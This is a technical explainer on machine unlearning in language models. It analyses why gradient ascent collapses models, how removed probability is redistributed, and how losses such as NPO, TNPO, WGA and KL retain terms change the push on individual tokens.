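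Wang and colleagues also measured the damage during training. Their measure, the G-effect, is the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on the data of interest. A negative value means the next unlearning step will make predictions on those data worse. A good method should have strongly negative values on the forget set and values of zero or more on all other data.

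In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained with gradient ascent on the 5% split for about 60 steps. The G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, and the G-effect on the other data followed almost the same curve. So each step that made the forget answers less predictable did similar harm to the model's performance on data it should have retained. Most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40. The values later moved back towards zero, but the model wasn't recovering, because each negative value adds to the earlier damage.

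For gradient ascent, the two gradients on the forget set are the same vector with opposite signs, so the G-effect is minus the squared length of that vector. If both gradients are averaged the same way, a G-effect of −350,000 implies a gradient with a length of about 590. The gradient with respect to the logits at a single position has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}$, so the rest must come from adding up the tokens in an answer and from how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights.

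The effect differed greatly between parts of the model:

| Part of Llama-2-7B | G-effect under gradient ascent |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | negligible |
| First third of the layers | by far the largest |
| Middle and last thirds | much smaller |
| Output layer, which computes the logits | large, and did not settle near zero |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the output layer keeps scaling up the logits because doing so keeps reducing the loss, which has no lower limit. This agrees with Garg and colleagues' theorem about last-layer weights, although neither group set out to test the other's result. Wang and colleagues also interpret the large effect in the early layers as damage to general knowledge, which they believe is stored there. The measurement shows only where the gradients are large, not what the layers contain.

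Yin and colleagues later confirmed the collapse in a more recent model, a Llama-3.2-1B that had already unlearned the 10% split with a variant of NPO. They applied gradient ascent to it without a retain loss, and within about ten steps, each on a single example, the prediction loss on the retain set reached the hundreds. If this is the usual average per token, it is far worse than the loss of 11.8 for a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. To do so much worse, a model must be extremely confident in the wrong tokens.

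Yin and colleagues also report a model utility of 0.000 after gradient ascent. This is weaker evidence than the loss curve because it comes from one starting model, whereas they tested the alternatives on five, and because a single score near zero is enough to bring model utility down.

Gradient ascent does not always make a model collapse. In the comparison by Zhai and colleagues, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both kept most of their utility; for Llama-3.1-8B, utility fell only from 0.628 to 0.584. However, Llama-3.1-8B still correctly predicted 83% of the tokens in the forget answers, far more than the retrained model, so it had not forgotten enough.

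The growing push helps explain why gradient ascent so often either forgets too little or collapses. A well-memorised token starts with a push of 0.01 to 0.03, so its probability changes little at first. As the probability falls, the push grows and the fall speeds up. A model may go from still reproducing most of the answers to starting to break down in only a few steps. Stopping at the right moment would avoid both outcomes, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

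### Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so any probability the target token loses goes to other tokens. Xu and colleagues call this the "probability seesaw" in their paper on ReLearn. The comparison is incomplete because the lost probability can go to any of tens of thousands of other tokens, not just one.

The simplest assumption is that the other tokens share the gain in proportion to their existing probabilities, so that a token that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. This would be true if gradient ascent changed only the target's logit. But it also raises the other logits, and it raises the likelier ones more. For two alternatives $a$ and $b$, each update changes their ratio by

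$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} \leftarrow \frac{p_a}{p_b} \cdot e^{\eta\,(p_a - p_b)}$$

The likelier alternative pulls further ahead with every update, and it does so faster as the difference between the two grows.

The table shows an example of how the probabilities of four tokens, the model's whole vocabulary, change over twelve updates with a learning rate of 1. The target starts at 0.90, and the alternatives A, B and C start at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The last column gives the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty and ranges from 0 bits, when one token is certain, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. The bottom row shows what the final probabilities would be if the alternatives had kept their original ratios.

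| Updates | Target | A | B | C | Push on the target's logit | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.58 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.820 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.972 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| *12, ratios kept* | *0.002* | *0.599* | *0.299* | *0.100* | | *1.31* |

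The first four updates reduce the target's probability by less than a tenth, and the next six remove almost all of the rest. The assumption of constant ratios works well for the first update, which changes the ratio of A to B only from 2.00 to 2.06, but after twelve updates A is 45 times as likely as B. B and C gain probability at first but end up less likely than before unlearning, even though training never targeted them.

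For a small learning rate, the change in the log-probability of an alternative $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \eta \left[\, p_j + p_y(1 - p_y) - \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2 \,\right]$$

The first term is the rise in the token's own logit. The second is the token's relative gain from the probability the target loses, which is the same for every alternative. The last term lowers every token's probability because the rising logits of the alternatives increase the softmax denominator. At the start, the second term is 0.09 and the last is about 0.005, so all three alternatives gain. After ten updates, the second term is 0.07 and the last is 0.68. Only A, whose first term is 0.82, can still gain, and the probability it gains now comes from B and C as well as from the target.

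Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this pattern the squeezing effect. The less likely the penalised token already is, the more the leading alternative gains and the more the others lose. Ren describes the effect in preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and lowers the probability of the worse ones. *SPS* (2026) derives the same effect for reinforcement learning, where training penalises a model's own poor answers. The paper also extends the argument to whole sequences, where penalising one that is already unlikely lowers the probability of nearly every other sequence and concentrates probability on the most likely one.

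Gradient ascent keeps penalising tokens after they have become unlikely, so it meets the condition for squeezing at every position it has already unlearned. After the twelfth update, each step lowers the target's logit by about 1 and raises A's by about 1, so the target's probability falls by a factor of about 7. Another forty updates would take that probability below $10^{-36}$.

The entropy column shows why this is a poor way to produce ignorance. Entropy peaks around the eighth update, when the target and A are almost equally likely. By the twelfth, it is lower than it was before unlearning, and most of the probability is on a different token. Zhai and colleagues make this argument against all losses that simply reverse cross-entropy. Such a loss lowers the probability of one token without ensuring a flatter distribution, so the removed probability may move to a single substitute, such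 as a close synonym.

The strength of the effect depends on how evenly probability is spread among the alternatives. If A, B and C had started with equal probabilities, their ratios would never have changed, and each would have ended with about a third. Squeezing should therefore be slower where many continuations are about equally plausible, such as the choice of a first name, than where one clearly leads.

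### A confident model that repeats itself

In tests by Cong and colleagues, the model that answered "the the the" had a sharper peak than the original model, as in the four-token example. They asked how Elvin Mammadov, one of TOFU's fictitious authors, has contributed to fiction literature, and plotted the five most likely tokens for each unlearning method. The original model revealed the sensitive content of the answer with a confidence of 0.85, while the damaged model gave one token a probability of 0.93.

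Cong and colleagues chose this single question as an illustration, but their averages over TOFU's forget questions are consistent with it. The gradient-ascent model's answers had an average perplexity of 2.84, compared with 17.00 for the original model's.

Squeezing at one position explains why the model is confident, but not why it is confident in "the". The runner-up to a memorised word is normally another plausible word. If gradient ascent only moved probability from "Hina" to the runner-up, the model would give the author a different first name, and the answer would be false but fluent, much like a retrained model's. Gu and colleagues found that the probability often moves to rare or irrelevant tokens instead. The logits in a real model can't move independently, because an update that suppresses a word at one position changes weights that the model uses at every position.

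## Why structural tokens are caught and how the whole response suffers

Most tokens in a forget answer are words the model also needs in other text. Ren and colleagues argue that training the model against phrases such as "The author of" and "was born in" harms it unnecessarily, but they don't measure the harm.

The argument depends on an update in one answer reaching other answers through shared weights. The last layer shows how this can happen. It holds a separate list of weights $w_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary, and it computes the token's logit at any position as the dot product $w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations from the layer below. Suppose "is" is the target at a forget position with activations $h$, and the model gives it a probability of $p$ there. One step of gradient ascent changes the weights for "is" by $-\eta(1-p)h$. At any other position, with activations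 $h'$, the logit of "is" then changes by

$$\Delta z_{\text{is}} = -\eta\,(1-p)\; h \cdot h'$$

If the two contexts produce similar activations, the dot product is positive and "is" becomes less likely in both. The contexts "The author's name" and "The author's full name" presumably do produce similar activations. Every "is" in the forget set changes the same list of weights, so the effects can add up. "Hina" has its own list, which few retain answers use. Earlier layers have no separate list for each output token, so updates there can interfere more.

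A retain loss pushes in the opposite direction, but only in response to damage. When "is" has a probability of 0.99 in a retain answer, the push is 0.01, and it reaches 0.5 only once the probability has fallen to 0.5.

Counts of labelled tokens confirm that most tokens are structural. The G-effect measurements by Wang and colleagues show that gradient ascent on whole answers conflicts with predictions on other data, but they don't separate the contributions of names and connectives. The claim that structural tokens cause most of the conflict is therefore an inference, which two papers have tried to make precise.

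### Retain conflict

Yüce and colleagues define a structural token by what it would cost to suppress it. Let $R(\theta)$ be the retain loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $R^*$ be the lowest value that any parameters can reach. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ its lowest possible value. The retain conflict of a set of tokens $A$ is

$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta \left[\, R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i \in A} \big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\big) \right]$$

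This is the lowest combined loss from damaging performance on the retain set and failing to suppress the tokens in $A$. It is close to zero if some model can suppress those tokens well and still perform well on the retain set.

Suppose the forget loss is the token's probability $p$, so its minimum is 0. Suppose also that "is" occurs once in the forget set and once in the retain set, in contexts the model can't tell apart, so its probability must be the same in both. Adding the retain loss, $-\log p$, gives a combined loss of $p - \log p$. This is 2.40 at a probability of 0.1, 1.19 at 0.5 and 1.00 at 1, so the loss is lowest when "is" isn't suppressed at all, and its retain conflict is 1. "Hina" never occurs in the retain set, so its probability can fall to zero without raising the retain loss, and its retain conflict is 0.

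Yüce and colleagues assume that real tokens separate in the same way. They assume that a single model can suppress all the forget-specific tokens together with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, while suppressing any one structural token gives a loss of at least $\varepsilon + \delta$, for some positive $\delta$. Under this assumption, they prove that choosing the tokens and the parameters jointly to minimise the total loss selects exactly the forget-specific tokens. The proof also requires the correct number of such tokens as an input.

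The theorem doesn't cover plain gradient ascent. Its loss has no minimum, so $\ell_{\min}$ does not exist and the retain conflict is undefined. For losses that do have a minimum, computing one token's conflict would require fully optimising the model, which Yüce and colleagues call intractable, so the conflict has not been measured directly. Token scores that they trained on the same principle give indirect support, ranking forget-specific tokens above structural ones about 75% of the time.

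The assumption may also be too strong for large models. The minimum is taken over every setting of the parameters, including one that suppresses "is" only in the answer about Hina Ameen. The retain questions name other people, so a model can distinguish the contexts, and one that can memorise 4,000 answers can probably memorise some exceptions. The retain conflict of "is" could then be close to zero, even though ordinary training, which moves in small steps from the original model, would do a lot of damage on the way to that setting.

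### Signal and noise in the gradient

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, analyse the steps themselves. They assume that certain directions in parameter space remove the targeted knowledge, and they call the space of these directions $U$. If $g$ is the gradient added up over all the tokens in an answer, the part of $g$ inside $U$ is signal and the part outside is noise:

$$\text{SNR}(g) = \frac{\lVert P_U\, g \rVert^2}{\lVert P_{U^\perp}\, g \rVert^2}$$

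Here $P_U$ keeps the part inside $U$, and $P_{U^\perp}$ keeps the rest. For an answer with $T$ tokens, of which $|K|$ carry the targeted knowledge, they conclude that updating only on those $|K|$ tokens improves the ratio by a factor on the order of $T/|K|$. In the running example, with eight tokens and two names, the factor would be about 4.

The result needs several assumptions:

- On average, the gradients of knowledge-carrying tokens lie entirely inside $U$, and those of all other tokens lie entirely outside it.
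- There is a limit on how strongly the noise from different tokens is correlated.
- The selection includes every knowledge-carrying token.
- The other tokens produce most of the noise.

Wu and Zhou describe the first assumption as an empirical observation, but their experiments measure forgetting and utility, not the directions of the gradients.

The factor depends heavily on how the tokens' contributions are correlated. If each of the eight tokens contributes one unit of squared noise and the contributions are unrelated, the whole answer has 8 units and the two names have 2, which gives the predicted factor of 4. If all the contributions point the same way, as when repeated updates against common words add up, their lengths add before squaring, so the totals are 64 and 4 and the factor is 16. If the contributions partly cancel, the factor can be less than 4. The proof does not account for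 these differences because it divides upper limits on the two amounts of noise, which does not guarantee the same ratio for the noise itself, so $T/|K|$ is best read as a rough guide.

Even a correct ratio would not show that the noise damages grammar, because a change outside $U$ might have no effect on what the model writes.

### Measurements by type of token

NPO applies one factor to a whole answer, so it treats all tokens in that answer alike, as gradient ascent does. In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report the probabilities of individual tokens before and after unlearning the Harry Potter books with NPO. They labelled 14 tokens as related to Harry Potter and 15 as non-sensitive. The table shows some of each.

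| Token | Label | Probability before | Change after NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | non-sensitive | 0.9999 | 0.00% |
| by | non-sensitive | 0.9981 | +0.15% |
| 's | non-sensitive | 0.8079 | −10.29% |
| the | non-sensitive | 0.5781 | −37.63% |
| a | non-sensitive | 0.3049 | −52.76% |
| Snape | Harry Potter | 0.9975 | −0.59% |
| oldemort (from "Voldemort") | Harry Potter | 0.9964 | −100% |
| Az (from "Azkaban") | Harry Potter | 0.9876 | −51.04% |
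| phoenix | Harry Potter | 0.6714 | +10.04% |

Across the full lists, the Harry Potter tokens lost 23% of their probability on average and the non-sensitive tokens lost 7%. The loss among non-sensitive tokens was concentrated where grammar allows more than one word, such as "a" or "the". Ten of the 15 non-sensitive tokens started with a probability above 0.998, and none of them changed by more than 0.15%. The four that started below 0.9 all fell.

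These are a few dozen hand-picked tokens, and the unlearning may have been incomplete. In the main Harry Potter experiment without retain data, NPO only reduced the model's score for knowledge of the books from 40.0 to 25.2. Gradient ascent reduced that score to zero but also removed much of the model's general knowledge, so it might also suppress connectives that survived NPO.

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) made a larger measurement on RULE, a reinforcement-learning method that gives a whole response a single reward and so also treats its tokens alike. On 300 questions and answers about Stephen King, they compared the model's next-token distributions before and after unlearning, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average divergence was 0.770 at positions where the next token carried the targeted knowledge and 0.246 at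 other positions.

The change per token was thus about three times as large at knowledge tokens, where it should occur, as at ordinary tokens. But knowledge tokens made up only 9.3% of the original model's responses to forget questions on RWKU, the benchmark these questions came from. If the share was similar in the 300 examples, ordinary tokens accounted for about three quarters of the total change. Some of that change may be intended, since RULE trains the model to refuse questions about the target and a refusal needs different ordinary words, so the experiment can't show how much of the change was damage.

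A language model's attention weights determine how much each position draws on each earlier token. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) flattened these weights so that every position drew more evenly on the whole context. They measured the prediction loss on TOFU answers in which GPT-4o had labelled the factual and function tokens. As the flattening increased, the loss rose far more sharply for factual tokens than for function tokens.

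The result suggests that recalling a fact depends on precise links to particular earlier words, while function words can be predicted from looser cues. If so, it should be possible to remove a fact and keep the grammar. However, the test did not involve gradient ascent, and enough flattening makes the model's output incoherent too.

### How large the push on structural tokens is

Most terms in a uniform loss are for tokens that hold no secret, as the usual argument says, but it is less clear that these tokens account for most of the update. The size of the gradient on a target token's logit is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. In the Harry Potter example, it is initially 0.0001 for "in" and 0.42 for "the", about 4,200 times as large. This fits the table, where the probability of "in" did not change and "the" lost more than a third of its probability.

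The model is often nearly certain of names too. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, informative tokens in the 10% split started with an average probability of 0.957, which implies an average initial push of 0.043. Many structural tokens were closer to 1. When the researchers used 1 minus the probability as a score for picking out informative tokens, the AUC was 0.66. This means a randomly chosen informative token had a larger push than a randomly chosen structural one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yüce and colleagues ran nearly the reverse test, scoring tokens higher when the model was more confident, and got 33%.

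These figures allow a rough estimate of how the first update is split between forget-specific and structural tokens. If a quarter of the tokens are forget-specific, with an average probability of 0.957, and the rest are structural, with an average of 0.99, then structural tokens make up 75% of the answer but receive only about 41% of the total push. The 0.99 is a guess, and the estimate is sensitive to it. An average of 0.98 would raise the share to 58%.

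A high starting probability does not protect a structural token for long. The formula for a single position is the same for every target, so a run long enough to dislodge a name that starts at 0.998 will also dislodge a comma with the same starting probability. Once the comma's probability begins to fall, the push on it grows just as it does for the name. Only something outside that formula can protect the comma, such as the retain loss or the many other contexts that support it. Starting probability also can't explain why "oldemort" vanished while "Snape" hardly moved, since both started above 0.996. How tokens share weights presumably matters at least as much as where they start.

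### Why a model trained against "the" repeats "the"

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "the" wherever it appears in a forget answer, yet one of the damaged models described above answered a question with "the the the". Ren and colleagues note that gradient ascent doesn't specify what a model should write instead of the forgotten answer. That explains why the output is uncontrolled, but not why the model repeats a word that training made less likely. The cause does not seem to be settled, though the mechanics of training suggest some possibilities.

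The loss only covers contexts that occur in the forget answers. For example, training lowers the probability of "the" after "wrote in", but no forget answer contains "the the", so no term of the loss directly penalises a second "the" after the first.

The update also raises the logit of "the" wherever the target is some other word, in proportion to the probability of "the" there. A common word is a plausible alternative at many positions, so these small rises could outweigh the falls. In a 20-token answer where "the" is the target once and has a probability of 0.06 at each of the other 19 positions, the downward push is at most 1 and the upward pushes add up to 1.14. If the activations at all 20 positions were similar, "the" would become more likely overall. This can't happen at the start of training, because the model gives almost no probability to alternatives in a memorised answer, but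 it could happen once the targets' probabilities have fallen.

This explanation would fit "the" and "at", but it fits less well with GradDiff's dollar signs or the rare tokens that Gu and colleagues observed. Researchers could test it by recording which tokens gain probability at each forget position throughout a run and checking whether the model later repeats the tokens that gain most often.

Repetition may also sustain itself. Language models learn from ordinary text that a sequence repeated several times usually keeps repeating, so a model that writes "the" two or three times in a row may assign a high probability to another "the" for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

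### From one wrong word to a broken answer

In training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, but when it answers a question, it has only the question and the tokens it has already written. A mistake therefore becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

Suppose a damaged model begins "The author's name" and then writes "the" instead of "is". It must continue from "The author's name the", a prefix that rarely occurs in normal text. The original model might recover by continuing with, for example, "author uses is". In the damaged model, the weights that would guide this recovery have also changed, so another error is more likely, and each error makes the context less like normal text.

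Small changes in each token's probability can have large effects on a whole answer. If a model samples from its probabilities and has a 99.9% chance of choosing an acceptable token at each step, it produces 30 tokens without an error 97% of the time. At 95% per token, the figure drops to 21%. If the model always picks its most likely token, the change is more abrupt. A connective's probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.55 without changing the answer, but once an alternative becomes more likely, the model makes the same mistake every time it reaches that context.

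*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* lists this cascade as a limitation of every method that adjusts the loss token by token. Small changes to early predictions can redirect the rest of the response, and the paper describes a full analysis of the possible paths as infeasible. The cascade is a well-founded inference about how generation works, but how much it adds to the damage from unlearning has not been measured.

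A wrong word doesn't always lead to more errors. In the ReLearn experiments, the NPO model recovered after writing "at at", while the GradDiff model kept producing fragments. The difference suggests that an unfamiliar prefix ruins an answer only if the predictions after it are damaged too.

The cascade also means that token probabilities can miss damage to fluency. The measurements on Harry Potter tokens use a correct prefix at every position. A model could score well on nearly all of these tokens and still write nonsense if the few connectives it gets wrong come early in its answer.

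### Where the division breaks down

Whether a token is structural or forget-specific depends more on context than on the word itself. "Hina" is forget-specific in an answer that reveals an author's name, but structural if the question already contains the name, because repeating it reveals nothing. Xu, Qu and colleagues make a similar exception for refusals, where naming the person the model declines to discuss is harmless.

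Grammatical words can also carry facts. "She" reveals an author's gender, "were" in "her parents were doctors" may suggest they have died or retired, and "not" can reverse a medical diagnosis. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that their method, which looks for tokens that depend on the nouns in the question, may be less precise when pronouns or implicit references express a fact. Yüce and colleagues likewise accept that a clean separation may hold only approximately in natural language.

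Xu, Qu and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changed the first token of each piece of knowledge and left the later tokens largely unaffected. Once the model has the beginning of a name, the remaining tokens are almost as predictable as a grammatical ending. They are part of the information to be forgotten, but suppressing them may add little if the model no longer writes the first token.

The division between knowledge and structural tokens is hardest to apply to copyrighted text. In responses on MUSE, a benchmark that includes the Harry Potter books, the same researchers classified at most 17% of tokens as knowledge, mainly by searching for names and other entities. A loss restricted to those tokens would leave more than four fifths of a copied passage without any direct penalty, including most of the wording that copyright protects. The loss doesn't have to make every "the" unlikely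 to stop a verbatim copy, since changing a few words can lead the model to write something different from the original. But if someone supplies the next line of the book, the model may resume copying from there.

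## Losses that change the push on every token

Developers can make gradient ascent less destructive without first working out which tokens carry the secret. They can let the push on the tokens fade as the model forgets them, or they can train the model to give a different answer. Both methods usually include a retain loss, which has its own limits.

### What a retain loss can protect

GradDiff's retain loss trains the model to predict the recorded tokens of the retain answers. A KL term instead keeps the model's next-token probabilities on those answers close to the original model's. If the original model gave token $k$ a probability of $q_k$ and the current model gives it $p_k$, the version of the term that Zare Zade and colleagues use moves the logit by

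$$z_k \leftarrow z_k - \eta\,(p_k - q_k)$$

The KL term's push is zero when the model's probabilities match the original model's. Suppose the recorded word is "the", but "a" would also fit, so the original model gave "the" a probability of 0.58. The ordinary retain loss pushes that probability towards 1, while the KL term holds it at 0.58 and also preserves the probabilities of alternatives such as "a". Wang and colleagues combined each term with NPO and measured the G-effect. The KL term better preserved performance on retained data, and they recommend it as the default.

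Either term can protect wording that forget and retain answers share. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 while unlearning the 10% split of TOFU with NPO. Model utility rose with the weight, as expected, but forget quality also rose until the weight reached about 2. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the answer templates while NPO removes the facts, making the answers more like a retrained model's. Forget quality fell at higher weights, possibly because the forget loss had become too weak relative to the retain loss.

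A retain loss offers little protection in contexts unlike any in the retain set, and it doesn't specify how the model should answer a forget question. A forget loss that never weakens can also outweigh it. Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent with a KL term on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. On the 1% split, Llama's model utility fell only from 0.635 to 0.538. On the 5% and 10% splits, both models ended with a utility of zero.

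### NPO: one fading weight per answer

Negative preference optimization, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, weakens the forget loss as the model forgets. It is derived from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The forget set supplies only rejected answers, so NPO drops the preferred half of the DPO loss. Write $r$ for the probability of a whole forget answer divided by its probability under the original model. The loss for that answer is

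$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio starts at 1 and falls during unlearning. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the push fades. The loss can't fall below zero, whereas the loss for gradient ascent has no lower limit.

When $\beta$ is very small, NPO is almost the same as gradient ascent. In that case $r^\beta = e^{\beta \log r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta \log r$, so

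$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(2 + \beta \log r\right) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r$$

The first term is constant. The second is the gradient-ascent loss minus the answer's original log-probability, which is also constant. The approximation becomes exact as $\beta$ approaches 0.

For larger values of $\beta$, the derivative of the loss shows how the push fades:

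$$W = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}}{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

The same derivative for gradient ascent is 1, so NPO's gradient for each answer is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $W$. The table shows how $W$ falls as the answer's log-probability falls.

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | W, β = 0.1 | W, β = 0.5 | W, β = 1 |
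|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 12.4 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

The last row corresponds to correct forgetting in the Hina Ameen example, where the log-probability of the answer falls from −0.1 to −12.5. By then, NPO has almost stopped pushing if $\beta = 0.5$, but if $\beta = 0.1$ it still pushes at nearly half strength and will overshoot. The formula compares the current model with the original rather than a retrained one, so developers have to find a suitable $\beta$ by experiment.

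NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, so the balance between the push on "is" and the push on "Hina" is the same as under gradient ascent. The shared weight does help once the name has become very unlikely, because the push on the grammar around it also fades. But the weight depends only on the total fall in the answer's log-probability, whichever tokens it comes from. If each token in a 60-token answer loses 8% of its probability, the log-probability of the answer falls by 5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight is then only 0.15, although the model would probably still write the same answer.

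Wang and colleagues found that NPO tended to give larger weights to answers that the model could unlearn with little harm to retained data, so NPO does more than stop training early. However, it also gave small weights to some answers that could have been unlearned effectively and without harm, and moderate weights to some whose unlearning did a lot of harm.

NPO clearly outperformed gradient ascent in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. On the 5% and 10% splits, only versions of NPO reached a forget quality above 0.05. With a heavier retain loss, NPO passed that threshold even when forgetting 50% or 90% of the authors. In their samples, NPO answered forget questions in fluent sentences with the wrong facts. But in the ReLearn experiments, NPO's answers to TOFU forget questions were mostly unreadable, even with a retain loss. Training settings presumably account for much of the difference,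 so a fading weight doesn't guarantee fluency.

SimNPO is a variant of NPO that removes the original model from the formula. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong et al.) describes it as a way to avoid bias from comparison with the original model. SimNPO still applies the forget loss to whole answers.

### Separate weights for each token

Wang and colleagues also tried giving each token its own NPO weight. In token-wise NPO (TNPO), the weight for a token with current probability $p$ and original probability $p_0$ is

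$$w = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 4$, the setting for the 5% split, a token that has lost half its original probability has a weight of only 0.12. This low weight stops the runaway effect of gradient ascent.

The weights don't identify the informative tokens, though. In one forget answer, an author has won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize". TNPO gave small weights to "Ir" and "ill", the first pieces of "Irwin" and "illustrious", and a fairly large one to "his". Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this was a flaw or a difference between how models and people process text.

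The formula suggests a simpler explanation: a small weight may just mean that the model has already forgotten the token, since every token starts with a weight of 1 and loses weight as its probability falls. Late in training, the tokens that still have large weights are those unlearning has not yet affected, many of them structural. Unlike NPO, TNPO keeps pushing on "is" after the model has forgotten the name. The damage stays limited because the push on a nearly certain token is small, and because the weight shrinks if the token's probability starts to fall.

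### Weighted gradient ascent

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), another method from Wang and colleagues, multiplies each token's term in the gradient-ascent loss by a power of the token's current probability. It doesn't require the original model. The resulting gradient depends on whether the weight is treated as a constant during differentiation.

If the weight $p^a$ is held fixed, it simply scales the usual push on the target's logit:

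$$\text{push} = p^{a}(1 - p)$$

This is also the derivative of $p^a / a$ with respect to the logit. Fixed-weight WGA therefore amounts to minimising a power of the probability instead of its logarithm, and for $a = 1$ it minimises the probability itself. This power cannot fall below zero, and the push vanishes as the token's probability approaches zero.

If the weight is part of the loss, training minimises $p^b \log p$ and the derivative has an extra factor:

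$$\text{push} = p^{b}(1 - p)(1 + b \log p)$$

The last factor is zero when $p = e^{-1/b}$, which is 0.37 for $b = 1$. In this version, the loss is lowest at that value, so training lowers $p$ when it is above the value and raises it when it is below, rather than always pushing it toward zero.

The table compares the versions with plain gradient ascent. A negative number means that the update raises the target's logit.

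| Probability of the target | Gradient ascent | Fixed weight, a = 1 | Fixed weight, a = 5 | Weight inside the loss, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| 0.37 | 0.630 | 0.233 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.048 | 0.0000003 | −0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | almost 0 | −0.006 |

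The results of Wang and colleagues fit the fixed-weight version better. They used an exponent of 5 on the 5% split. With the weight inside the loss, training would push token probabilities toward 0.82, high enough that the model would usually still write those tokens. But their model could reproduce almost none of the forget answers.

WGA might seem to favour the wrong tokens, because at the start of unlearning the model is often more certain of structural tokens than of names, and so they receive more weight. With $a = 5$, a token with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.95, so the push on a nearly certain comma is almost the same as under gradient ascent. The informative tokens measured in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* had an average probability of 0.957, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.80.

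WGA limits collapse because its push on a token stays small and eventually fades as the token's probability falls. With $a = 5$, the push on the comma peaks at 0.067, when the comma's probability is 0.83. Under gradient ascent, the push would keep growing, to about 0.5 when the probability reaches 0.5. A retain loss of ordinary strength can counteract a push as small as WGA's. The optimiser, AdamW, also helps because it largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, so as the forget loss fades, its updates increasingly follow the retain loss.

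WGA also pushes only weakly on tokens that the model predicted without much confidence from the start, such as "the" in the Harry Potter measurements, which had a probability of 0.58. Gradient ascent would begin with a push of 0.42 on that token, whereas WGA with $a = 5$ would begin with 0.03. This suggests that WGA would protect the connectives that NPO damaged, but it would also be slow to remove a fact that the model predicted without much confidence.

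The next table compares the methods on the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, each with a KL term. Extraction strength is higher when a model needs less of an answer as a prompt to complete the rest. It should be low for forget answers and high for retain answers.

| Method | Extraction strength, forget | Extraction strength, retain | Model utility | Forget quality (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.635 | −32.1 |
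| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.000 | −12.4 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.529 | −10.0 |
| TNPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.635 | −32.1 |
| WGA | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.644 | −16.3 |

Fading the push on each token separately protects the model better than NPO's shared weight. TNPO and WGA, which work this way, removed more of the forget answers than NPO and kept full utility, but the model reproduced the retain answers less well than before.

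Neither WGA nor TNPO made the model resemble a retrained one. The threshold of 0.05 is about −3.0 on this logarithmic scale, and every method scored far below it. TNPO scored no better than the model before unlearning. Wang and colleagues aim to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, not to imitate retraining, and they consider WGA and TNPO more practical than NPO despite these scores. A loss that fades at the same rate for every fact contains no information about how likely each token should be after correct forgetting.

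### Training a different answer

A fading loss limits how far a token's probability falls, but it doesn't determine which token takes its place. Training on a replacement answer does both. Suppose the old answer continues with $y$ and the replacement continues with $v$ from the same point. Ordinary training on the replacement changes the two logits by

$$z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\,(1 - p_v), \qquad z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\, p_y$$

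The push against the old token fades as that token becomes unlikely. The removed probability goes to a word the developer chose.

Training on a replacement answer directly affects the old answer only at positions the two share. After they diverge, the model learns to continue the replacement, and the loss doesn't cover the later words of the old answer in their original context. Someone who supplies the beginning of the old answer might therefore still get the rest.

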